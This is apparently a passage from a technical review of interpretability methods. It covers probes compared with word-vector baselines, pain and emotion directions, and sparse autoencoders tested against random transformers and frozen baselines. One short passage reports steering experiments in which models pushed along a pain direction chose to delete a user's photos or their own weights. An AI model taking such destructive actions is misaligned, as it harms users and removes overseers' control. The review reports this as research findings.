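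In Barenholtz's test, averaged word vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Together, the words contain a good deal of geographic information, although none of them states a coordinate. For example, the vectors for British spellings such as "organising" and "learnt" are close to those for the names of places further east, while the vectors for American universities such as Purdue are close to those for places further west.

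The language models still did much better. To find out what they did better, Barenholtz measured how well each probe ordered places within a country and people within a century. The next table covers only the places and people that have a Wikipedia article vector (explained at the end of this part). Paired numbers are for latitude and longitude, and r is a correlation.

| Representation | Places: R² | Within-country r | Median error (km) | Death year: R² | Within-century r | Median error (years) |
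|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 84 |

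R² is a poor measure of whether a model has a map. Predicting every place's coordinates as the average for its country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. This is higher than Llama-2, although the method gives Marseille and Calais the same coordinates. Barenholtz concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Richer word associations could also make these assignments possible, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

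The argument is weaker for dates. Death years in the table's sample have a standard deviation of about 480 years. For years spread evenly over a century, it is about 29, so differences within centuries account for (29/480)², or 0.4%, of the variance. A probe that put everyone in the right century would score almost 1, but it would also have produced a good timeline covering nearly three thousand years. The main question is whether the model or the probe puts the centuries in order.

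Leaving out whole groups tests this more directly. Barenholtz divided the historical figures into five periods and predicted each period with a probe trained on the other four. R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors tested, including −0.27 for the article vectors. The language models therefore still have a small advantage that information about the century cannot explain. When a whole continent was left out, probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's typical error for the Americas was 152 degrees of longitude. However, a probe trained without American places must extrapolate far beyond its training data, so it could fail here even if the model represented locations accurately.

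Another experiment by Barenholtz suggests that the ordinary probe underestimates Llama-2's knowledge of locations within countries. The experiment removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country label. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe fitted to the remaining activations still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. With the full activations, the correlations had been 0.35 and 0.23, presumably because the first probe mainly fitted differences between countries, which account for almost all the variance. Also removing what word vectors could linearly predict lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of the ordering within countries was not linearly predictable from the word vectors.

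Some of the language models' advantage comes from working out which place or person a name refers to. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles linked with it. Like word vectors, these are static, but each belongs to one known place or person. Replacing averaged word vectors with article vectors closed 54 to 64% of the gap to Llama-2 on coordinates and 88% of the gap on year of death.

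The article vectors have an advantage over a language model, both because they are already matched to the correct places and because the places in the dataset also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz therefore offers them as proof that fixed associations can support such scores, not as a fair comparison. Their R² for coordinates is about the same as Pythia's, but their median error is twice as large. Since R² depends on squared errors, Pythia must make some very large errors that offset its better precision on typical places.

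Processing in context does improve the probes' predictions. Probes on Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over the tokens of a place name, reached an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as probes on static word vectors. Probes on the model's later layers reached 0.88 for both on the same places.

### Pain and emotions

The other two claims are about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported in 2026 that 25 language models have a "pain axis", a direction in their activations that separates descriptions of pain from other descriptions. Their main dataset has 200 short first-person situations that end with "I feel:", half about pain and half about other things, such as fear or painless sensations. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for the other situations from the average for the painful ones, then removing the main sources of variation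 among the other situations.

Barenholtz repeated the calculation with averaged word vectors, which ranked a painful sentence above a painless one 85% to 88% of the time. The language models did so 91% to 100% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. An earlier check with keywords had reached only 73%, and its reviewers had concluded that the separation didn't depend on vocabulary. The word-vector results suggest that it largely does, since they close about half the gap between keywords and the language models.

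The language models did clearly better than word vectors on a separate set of intensely positive experiences. All the models separated these experiences from pain, while word vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. This makes sense if word vectors partly capture intensity.

Tagliabue and colleagues also argued that the direction is specific to pain, because its cosine with the direction for fear averaged only 0.12. But the examples they subtracted included fear, which lowers the cosine by construction. In a second version of their paper, they measured both directions against neutral sentences, and the cosine rose to 0.58. Word vectors showed the same pattern, with cosines of 0.54 to 0.61 against neutral sentences. The pain direction overlapped more with sadness in the language models, where the cosine was 0.38, than in word vectors, where it was 0.10 to 0.19.

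The emotion claim comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The critique *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) notes that they claim only that some internal states function like emotions, not that Claude feels anything. The researchers derived the directions from stories that Claude wrote under instructions never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so that the directions would capture the concept and not the word. But a story about a desperate man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest is full of words that often appear near "desperate".

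Anthropic did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 similar ones about 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated with the same instructions and a different model. Classifying new stories with averaged word vectors gave the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Using only the vector for each emotion's name, with no training stories, gave the right emotion 28 to 33% of the time. On Reddit comments, removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average ranking score by only about 0.01.

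Banning the emotion's name therefore doesn't rule out an explanation based on vocabulary. The experiment doesn't show how much better Claude's activations would do, because Barenholtz could not run Claude on the same stories.

### Evidence that word vectors cannot test

Researchers can change a model's activations and observe its behaviour, but they can't do this with static word vectors, which are not part of a larger computation. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity tracks the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held its activity at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a work was written, the predicted decade changed in all three of their examples.

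The papers on pain and emotion report such effects too. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), pushing Claude's activations along emotion directions changes its preferences and how often it misbehaves. Models pushed along the pain direction sometimes chose to delete a user's photos or their own weights. These results show that the directions influence behaviour but don't establish what they represent, since a direction could affect behaviour by making a family of related words more likely. Barenholtz cites a proposal that emotion directions work this way.

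Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays nearly the same. Averaged word vectors barely change between these scenarios, so they cannot reproduce the results. Barenholtz thinks these scenarios and the steering experiments are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

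## Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations down into thousands of latents, and researchers work out afterwards what each one responds to. Unlike a probe, which can find only properties that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance, it needs no labels and can find things nobody thought to look for. But there is usually no list of right answers to check the latents against. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how easy its latents are to describe in words. By this standard, autoencoders trained on language models with random weights do about as well as those trained on trained models.

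### Training a sparse autoencoder

Single entries in an activation are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible explanation is superposition, in which a network gives each concept its own direction, a combination of entries, and may therefore represent more concepts than its activations have entries. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at a time.

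A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for these directions. It turns the activation x for one token into a longer list of latent activations f, and then rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constants b_d and b_e to reduce

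‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for every active latent, which keeps most latents at zero. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. A TopK autoencoder drops the second term and instead keeps the k largest latents for each token, setting the others to zero.

### Scoring latents by their descriptions

Large autoencoders have far too many latents for people to examine, so researchers use language models to interpret them. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe the usual procedure:

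1. Run a large collection of text through the target model and the autoencoder, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show a language model some passages in which a latent is active, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and test how well it predicts the latent's activity.

The third step, which yields the auto-interpretability score, has several versions. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the latent is on each token. In detection, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the language model predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens.

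For example, one latent in a trained model had the description "The color 'black' often describing or modifying a noun or a product". In a fuzzing test, a correctly marked passage might have "Black" marked in the book title *The Black Arrow*, while an incorrectly marked one might have a mark on a word where the latent was inactive. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. This latent scored 0.993.

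A high score means the latent follows a pattern that a language model can describe and recognize. The pattern could come from what the target model learned or from the text.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. An early version of the paper appeared in January 2025 under another title, and the version accepted for ICLR 2026 is called *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

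The researchers compared five variants of each model. A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input.

| Variant | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | From before training | From before training |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
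| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

They trained a separate TopK autoencoder for each variant and layer on 100 million tokens, though in the two largest models they covered only every second or every fourth layer. Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every entry in the activation and kept 32 latents active per token. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 entries, so each of its autoencoders had 262,144 latents. They drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and took the fuzzing test.

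The random variants scored far closer to the trained model than to the control across layers and model sizes, and the detection test gave similar results. Even the step-0 model, which had no trained weights, scored well. Trained weights also didn't guarantee a good score, since the control had all of them and scored near chance. The score evidently depends on a consistent link between tokens and activations, which random weights preserve.

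Scores rose with model size for every variant except the control. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific, and so easier to describe, as the autoencoder grows. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores generally fell from the early layers to the late ones. In the largest model, the trained variant's scores fell in the later layers.

The results were similar with ten times as much training text, and with 16 to 128 latents per entry. On Pythia-1B, the researchers also tried very small autoencoders, with two latents per entry and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the full-sized ones but had similar auto-interpretability scores, so the score was also a poor guide to how much of the activations an autoencoder captured.

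Measures of reconstruction were again similar for the trained and random variants. The re-randomized models resembled the trained one more than the step-0 model did, especially in the total size of the latents' activations in larger models. Heap and colleagues think this is because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomizing keeps the trained sizes. The step-0 model is therefore the cleanest null model of the three, since the re-randomized models retain some effects of training and one of them also keeps the trained embeddings, as Proj0 did for ELMo.

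One common measure, loss recovered, means nothing for a random network. It is the completeness score that Barez and colleagues use for rebuilt activations:

(H₀ − H_SAE) / (H₀ − H_model)

Here H is the prediction error with zeros in place of the activations (H₀), with the rebuilt activations (H_SAE) and with the real ones (H_model). If these are 11, 3.4 and 3 for a trained model, the score is (11 − 3.4)/(11 − 3) = 0.95. A random model predicts very badly even with its real activations, so all three errors are about the same and the score is a ratio of two numbers close to zero.

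### Single tokens and broader concepts

The latents from the random and trained models look quite different. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 12 was most active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, simulators for medical students or running shoes. In a re-randomized version, a latent in layer 28 was most active on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. In the trained model, a latent in layer 20 was active on parts of several surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

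To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues took the passages in which a latent was most active and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in the vocabulary. The token entropy is H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ. It is zero if a latent is active on only one token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was lower in the random models and did not rise in the same way, so their late layers produced much the same single-token latents as their early ones. The control had high entropy everywhere, as expected for latents that respond to noise.

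The scores of individual latents help explain why this doesn't show in the averages. For each layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B, the table shows the two randomly chosen latents for which the paper gives details.

| Layer | Fuzzing scores | Token entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.961, 0.970 | 0.009, 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.993, 0.841 | 0.096, 0.233 |
| 8 | 0.797, 0.962 | 0.097, 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.839, 0.967 | 0.443, 0.164 |
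| 16 | 0.957, 0.867 | 0.414, 0.544 |
| 20 | 0.900, 0.769 | 0.639, 0.434 |
| 24 | 0.698, 0.795 | 0.738, 0.448 |
| 28 | 0.713, 0.625 | 0.423, 0.484 |

Sixteen latents are too few for firm conclusions, but they fit the pattern in the larger sample. A latent that is active on a single word is easy to describe, and a language model can pass the fuzzing test by checking for that word. Latents that are active on a wider range of text are harder to describe. A higher average score can therefore mean that an autoencoder's latents are simpler.

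Entropy and score were negatively correlated in the random models and, more weakly, in the trained model. Only the trained model had latents that were high on both, such as one for surnames that had an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900.

Token entropy is a rough measure of how abstract a latent is. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of the trained GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They called a latent stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if this happened in at most 5%. Stable latents ranged from low-entropy ones for single words to high-entropy ones for broad concepts that many words can express. Unstable latents ranged from low-entropy ones for punctuation to high-entropy ones for fragments of words. A latent can therefore have high entropy without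 being abstract if it responds to a string of letters that occurs in many tokens.

Trained models also yield many latents for surface features of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones. Removing unstable latents from the reconstruction affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents. This suggests that in a trained model, too, a good description of a latent is weak evidence that the latent is important.

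### Why random activations look sparse

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for their result. The text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may add sparsity of their own.

The case for preservation is simple for a linear layer. Suppose the input is x = Dz + ε, where z lists the strengths of many concepts, most of them near zero, the columns of D are the concepts' directions, and ε is a little noise. A layer with weights W then gives

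Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same. If an autoencoder could find the concepts in the input, it may well find them in the output too.

Transformers also preserve tokens more directly. Each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. The autoencoders in this study used activations from the residual stream, so some trace of the current token was available at every layer. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and an autoencoder with 262,144 latents has enough for about five per token.

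To test whether random layers add sparsity, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data with 512 concepts in 256 dimensions, about five of them present at a time. They passed this data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread, through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. At the network's input, autoencoders could describe the structured data much more sparsely than the noise at the same accuracy. At its output, the structured data had only a slight advantage. The random network produced fairly sparse output regardless of the input.

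They then repeated the test with GloVe word vectors in place of the artificial data. The word vectors differed less from their matching noise to begin with than the artificial data had, and a random network made both the vectors and the noise easier to describe sparsely.

These experiments support both explanations but don't show which matters more in a transformer. The toy networks have no attention or residual stream. The researchers had no correct list of concepts for the network's output, so they used sparse reconstruction as a stand-in.

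However, the control narrows the possibilities. Sparsity that arises from noise may help an autoencoder reconstruct activations, but it can't make a latent match a description of the text, because that requires the same token to produce similar activations each time. Preservation is therefore probably the main reason for the high auto-interpretability scores, even if added sparsity contributes to the good reconstructions.

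### Tests that separate trained and random networks

In other studies, trained and random networks gave clearly different results. Bricken and colleagues made a random version of their one-layer language model by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix, which leaves the distribution of the weights unchanged. The autoencoder for this version had many latents that responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the researchers found no convincing interpretation for them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

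In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked autoencoders against a known list of properties, which were facts about the board position, such as a knight being on f3. They trained the autoencoders on the Othello network built by Li, Hopkins and colleagues and on a chess network with the same architecture. Both are small language models that learned only from lists of moves.

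Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over properties. F1 is high only if the latent is active on most boards with the property and on few without it. Board reconstruction uses 1,000 games to find the latents that indicate some property with at least 95% precision, then uses those latents to rebuild the board in 1,000 other games. The table shows the best result for each method.

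| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random chess network's coverage of 0.11 is close to what an uninformative latent could score. Chess has 768 properties, one for each combination of piece and square, but at most 32 pieces are on the board, so the average property holds at most 4.2% of the time. A latent that was always active would therefore have a coverage of up to 0.08 (2 × 0.042/1.042). Uninformative latents can score higher in Othello because it has only 128 properties and discs gradually fill the board.

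But board games may not be a good guide to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that decomposing an Othello network's activations required far more active latents than is usual for language models. In the higher layers, the number of active latents sometimes approached 128, the width of the network. Bricken and colleagues typically needed 10 to 20 for a layer of width 512.

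Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, report a clear difference on ordinary language models without using an autoencoder. They chose 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, and up to 50 words for each. For each entry in the activation, they measured how well its sign, positive or negative, separated the concept's words from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They counted a concept as discoverable at 0.75 or higher.

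| Model | Trained score | Random score | Discoverable in the random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

This shows that training matters, but not that the layers do. The method also found all 175 concepts in the trained embeddings of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, before any layer had processed them. The random networks had random embeddings too, so the trained embeddings could account for the whole difference. Comparing the trained models with networks that have trained embeddings and random layers, like one of the Pythia variants, would show how much the trained layers add. Nalagatla and colleagues also used only one random initialization per model.

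These results are compatible with those from Pythia. Like Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found single-token latents in their random network, but Bricken and colleagues didn't count them as evidence of learning. Such latents get full credit under fuzzing. The tests on board games and word categories instead start from properties that the identity of one token doesn't reveal. A knight's position depends on many moves, and the words for animals have nothing in common in a random network, because each has its own random embedding. The Othello probes gave a similar result, since a random network's activations revealed which squares were occupied but not the colours of the discs.

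### Correct descriptions of a random network

An autoencoder may describe a random network accurately. The latent for "trainers" identifies the step-0 model's consistent response to that token. On this view, the Pythia results don't count against autoencoders, because the latents correctly describe the simple computation that a random network performs.

This is a good defence of the latents, but it doesn't always apply to their descriptions. In a re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, one latent in layer 20 was most active on the token "Stark" in the names of the town Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the fictional hero Tony Stark. Its description was about nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description would think the random network had a concept of authority.

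Paulo and Belrose propose a test that needs no descriptions. A person or language model sees five passages, four in which a latent is active and one in which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A language model's scores for the latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's scores. The test avoids mistakes like the one about authority, but a single-token latent would probably score very well, since the same word would be marked in four of the five passages.

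The defence also doesn't help with claims about learning, because the untrained model has such latents too. The 2025 version of the Pythia paper suggested that autoencoders may provide limited insight into what a model computes. In the later version, Heap and colleagues limit their conclusion to the measures, saying that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. They add that autoencoders may still capture more in trained models. The entropy results support this narrower conclusion.

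A latent's effect on the model's output provides stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also had a language model use the descriptions of latents to predict which next tokens each latent made more likely. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for descriptions of single entries in the activation and 50% for random guessing. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on these effects, so the effects are an independent check. A random network should fail this check because its predictions have no sensible relation to the text.

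## Sparse autoencoders with random parts held fixed

Heap and colleagues randomized the target model and trained the autoencoder as usual. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept a trained target model and gave part of the autoencoder random values that training could not change, or could change only within limits. If such an autoencoder scores as well as a normal one, the score is no evidence that the normal one learned anything useful in that part.

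*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws a milder conclusion in its later ICML 2026 abstract than in its first version, from February 2026. The first version said that autoencoders fail at their core task, because they recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test, and suggested that they do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The later abstract limits the poor recovery to three of the four designs and concludes that current metrics are not enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The paper now mainly criticizes the metrics, and its results support that criticism much better than the original one.

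### Recovering known features

For the synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation was a weighted sum of about 20 of them. In the simpler setting, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature occurred in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three per million. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, to match the data. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

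When some features occurred more often than others, the JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, Matryoshka nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per sample. Plain TopK recovered 43% of the features under the same conditions. When all features occurred equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of 3,200 and explained 67% of the variance.

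An explained variance of 0.67 sounds like a success, but random directions do almost as well here. Take any vector x of length 1 and choose the k random directions with the highest cosines cᵢ to x. Add them up, using the cosines as weights. The sum has a component of S = Σcᵢ² along x, plus random components at right angles to x with a total squared length of about S. Scaled to the best size, it explains

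S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S)

of x. For the best 20 of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, S is about 1.6, so the sum explains about 0.6. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had therefore gained little from learning their directions. TopK's result shows that the problem was solvable.

The 9% figure, on the other hand, makes the failure with unequal frequencies look worse than it is, because the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Under the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. Missing the rarer features may still matter to someone looking for one of them.

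The features in this test occur independently, which is unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, and Korznikov and colleagues ran the four designs on it. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. All four explained at least 77% of the variance. Most designs again reconstructed well but recovered the features poorly, though the degree varied.

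### Three frozen baselines

The rest of the study used real activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, with 32 latents for every entry in the activation. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The three baselines restrict these parts differently:

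- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Its encoder trains normally.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, but they can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Its encoder trains normally too.
- The frozen encoder has random weights, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Besides explained variance and auto-interpretability, the researchers measured sparse probing and causal editing. In sparse probing, a classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a profession, from the one or five latents most associated with it. Guessing scores 0.5. In causal editing, the researchers copy latent values from one word's activation to another's, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people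 speak there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
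| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single baseline matches them on all three. The soft-frozen decoder matches them on causal editing and comes close on auto-interpretability, with an average of 0.88. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on causal editing. The frozen decoder also explains only 0.58 of the variance with the JumpReLU design, compared with 0.85 after full training.

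Even 0.57 overstates how well purely random directions work, because Korznikov and colleagues drew this baseline's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. The directions therefore already contained some information about the target model. With directions drawn uniformly, the explained variance was 0.40 to 0.46 on the two Gemma layers and 0.27 to 0.29 on Llama. The formula S / (1 + S) predicts about 0.41 and 0.30 for any vector in spaces of those sizes. A decoder with uniform random directions therefore rebuilds Gemma's activations about as well as arbitrary vectors, and the rise to 0.85 with training depends on structure in the activations.

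The causal editing scores also overstate how well the edits work. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so we learn little from a near-match there. One baseline on Llama had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, and it still scored 0.485.

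The later version of the paper includes significance tests, with three runs per autoencoder. Full training was significantly better than a frozen variant in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The claim that frozen variants "match" full training is therefore too strong for most of the comparisons.

Some of the closeness comes from noise in the metrics. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. Averaging over three runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. For five-latent probing, the threshold was 0.012, and the fully trained autoencoder in the table scores at least 0.05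 higher than every baseline.

There is also a simpler reason why freezing the decoder has little effect on some scores. Auto-interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the decoder's directions affect them only by influencing how the encoder trains. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Good scores on these two metrics therefore can't validate the decoder's learned directions, but they do depend on what the encoder learned.

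Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK's frozen variants also remain competitive on real activations, and they infer that TopK's good feature recovery is an artifact of the synthetic test. But if the metrics don't distinguish learned directions from random ones, these results can't show that TopK failed to learn the right directions in Gemma.

### How much a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

The soft-frozen decoder is the most competitive baseline, and Korznikov and colleagues regard its directions as nearly fixed. A cosine of 0.8 does sound close to 1. But if r is the random starting direction, the final direction can be

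d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any vector of length 1 at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√2304 = 1/48, or about 0.02. Any feature f is therefore almost at right angles to a typical r, so training can set u close to f. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with f, nearly 30 times the typical value for a random direction. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with f.

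Several latents together can match f more closely than one can. If four of them have the form 0.8rᵢ + 0.6f, their sum is 2.4f plus a random part of length about 1.6. The sum's cosine with f is 2.4/√(2.4² + 1.6²), or about 0.83, which would count as recovery in the synthetic test.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder must succeed by combining nearly fixed random directions with vanishingly small adjustments. The probability is right, but it shows only that no single latent can point exactly along the feature. The adjustments need not be small, since each direction can move by up to 37°.

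Their own experiment with stricter limits helps decide between the two readings. The next table adds the decoder that is fixed at the same kind of uniform random directions.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Free component | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
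| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

A free component of 0.31 closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and the fully trained decoder, and raises the causal editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues note that editing scores change little between limits of 0.80 and 0.95, and take this as a sign that the metric doesn't require learned directions. But the score drops to 0.56 when the directions can't move at all, which suggests instead that a small amount of learning is enough.

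In one-latent probing, by contrast, the completely frozen decoder scores slightly higher than all three soft-frozen ones, though the differences are within the variation between runs. Letting the directions move by up to 37° brought no visible benefit, so the paper's conclusion holds for this metric.

These baselines test whether a metric depends on what the autoencoder learned. They don't show that the latents are independent of the target model, because even a frozen encoder computes them from a trained model's activations, so a concept that Gemma separates clearly can still affect a random latent. Testing whether the metric depends on what the target model learned requires changing that model, as Heap and colleagues did.

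### Tests where trained directions do better

Follow-up work in 2026 has used similar baselines with other metrics. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained free and soft-frozen decoders on Gemma-2-2B for 12 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues had chosen the 0.8 limit partly because their directions were still near their starting points after 5 to 10% of training, when explained variance was already close to its final value. By the end of Noël's training run, directions in the free decoder had a median cosine of only 0.23 with their starting points, so directions don't necessarily stay near where they start.

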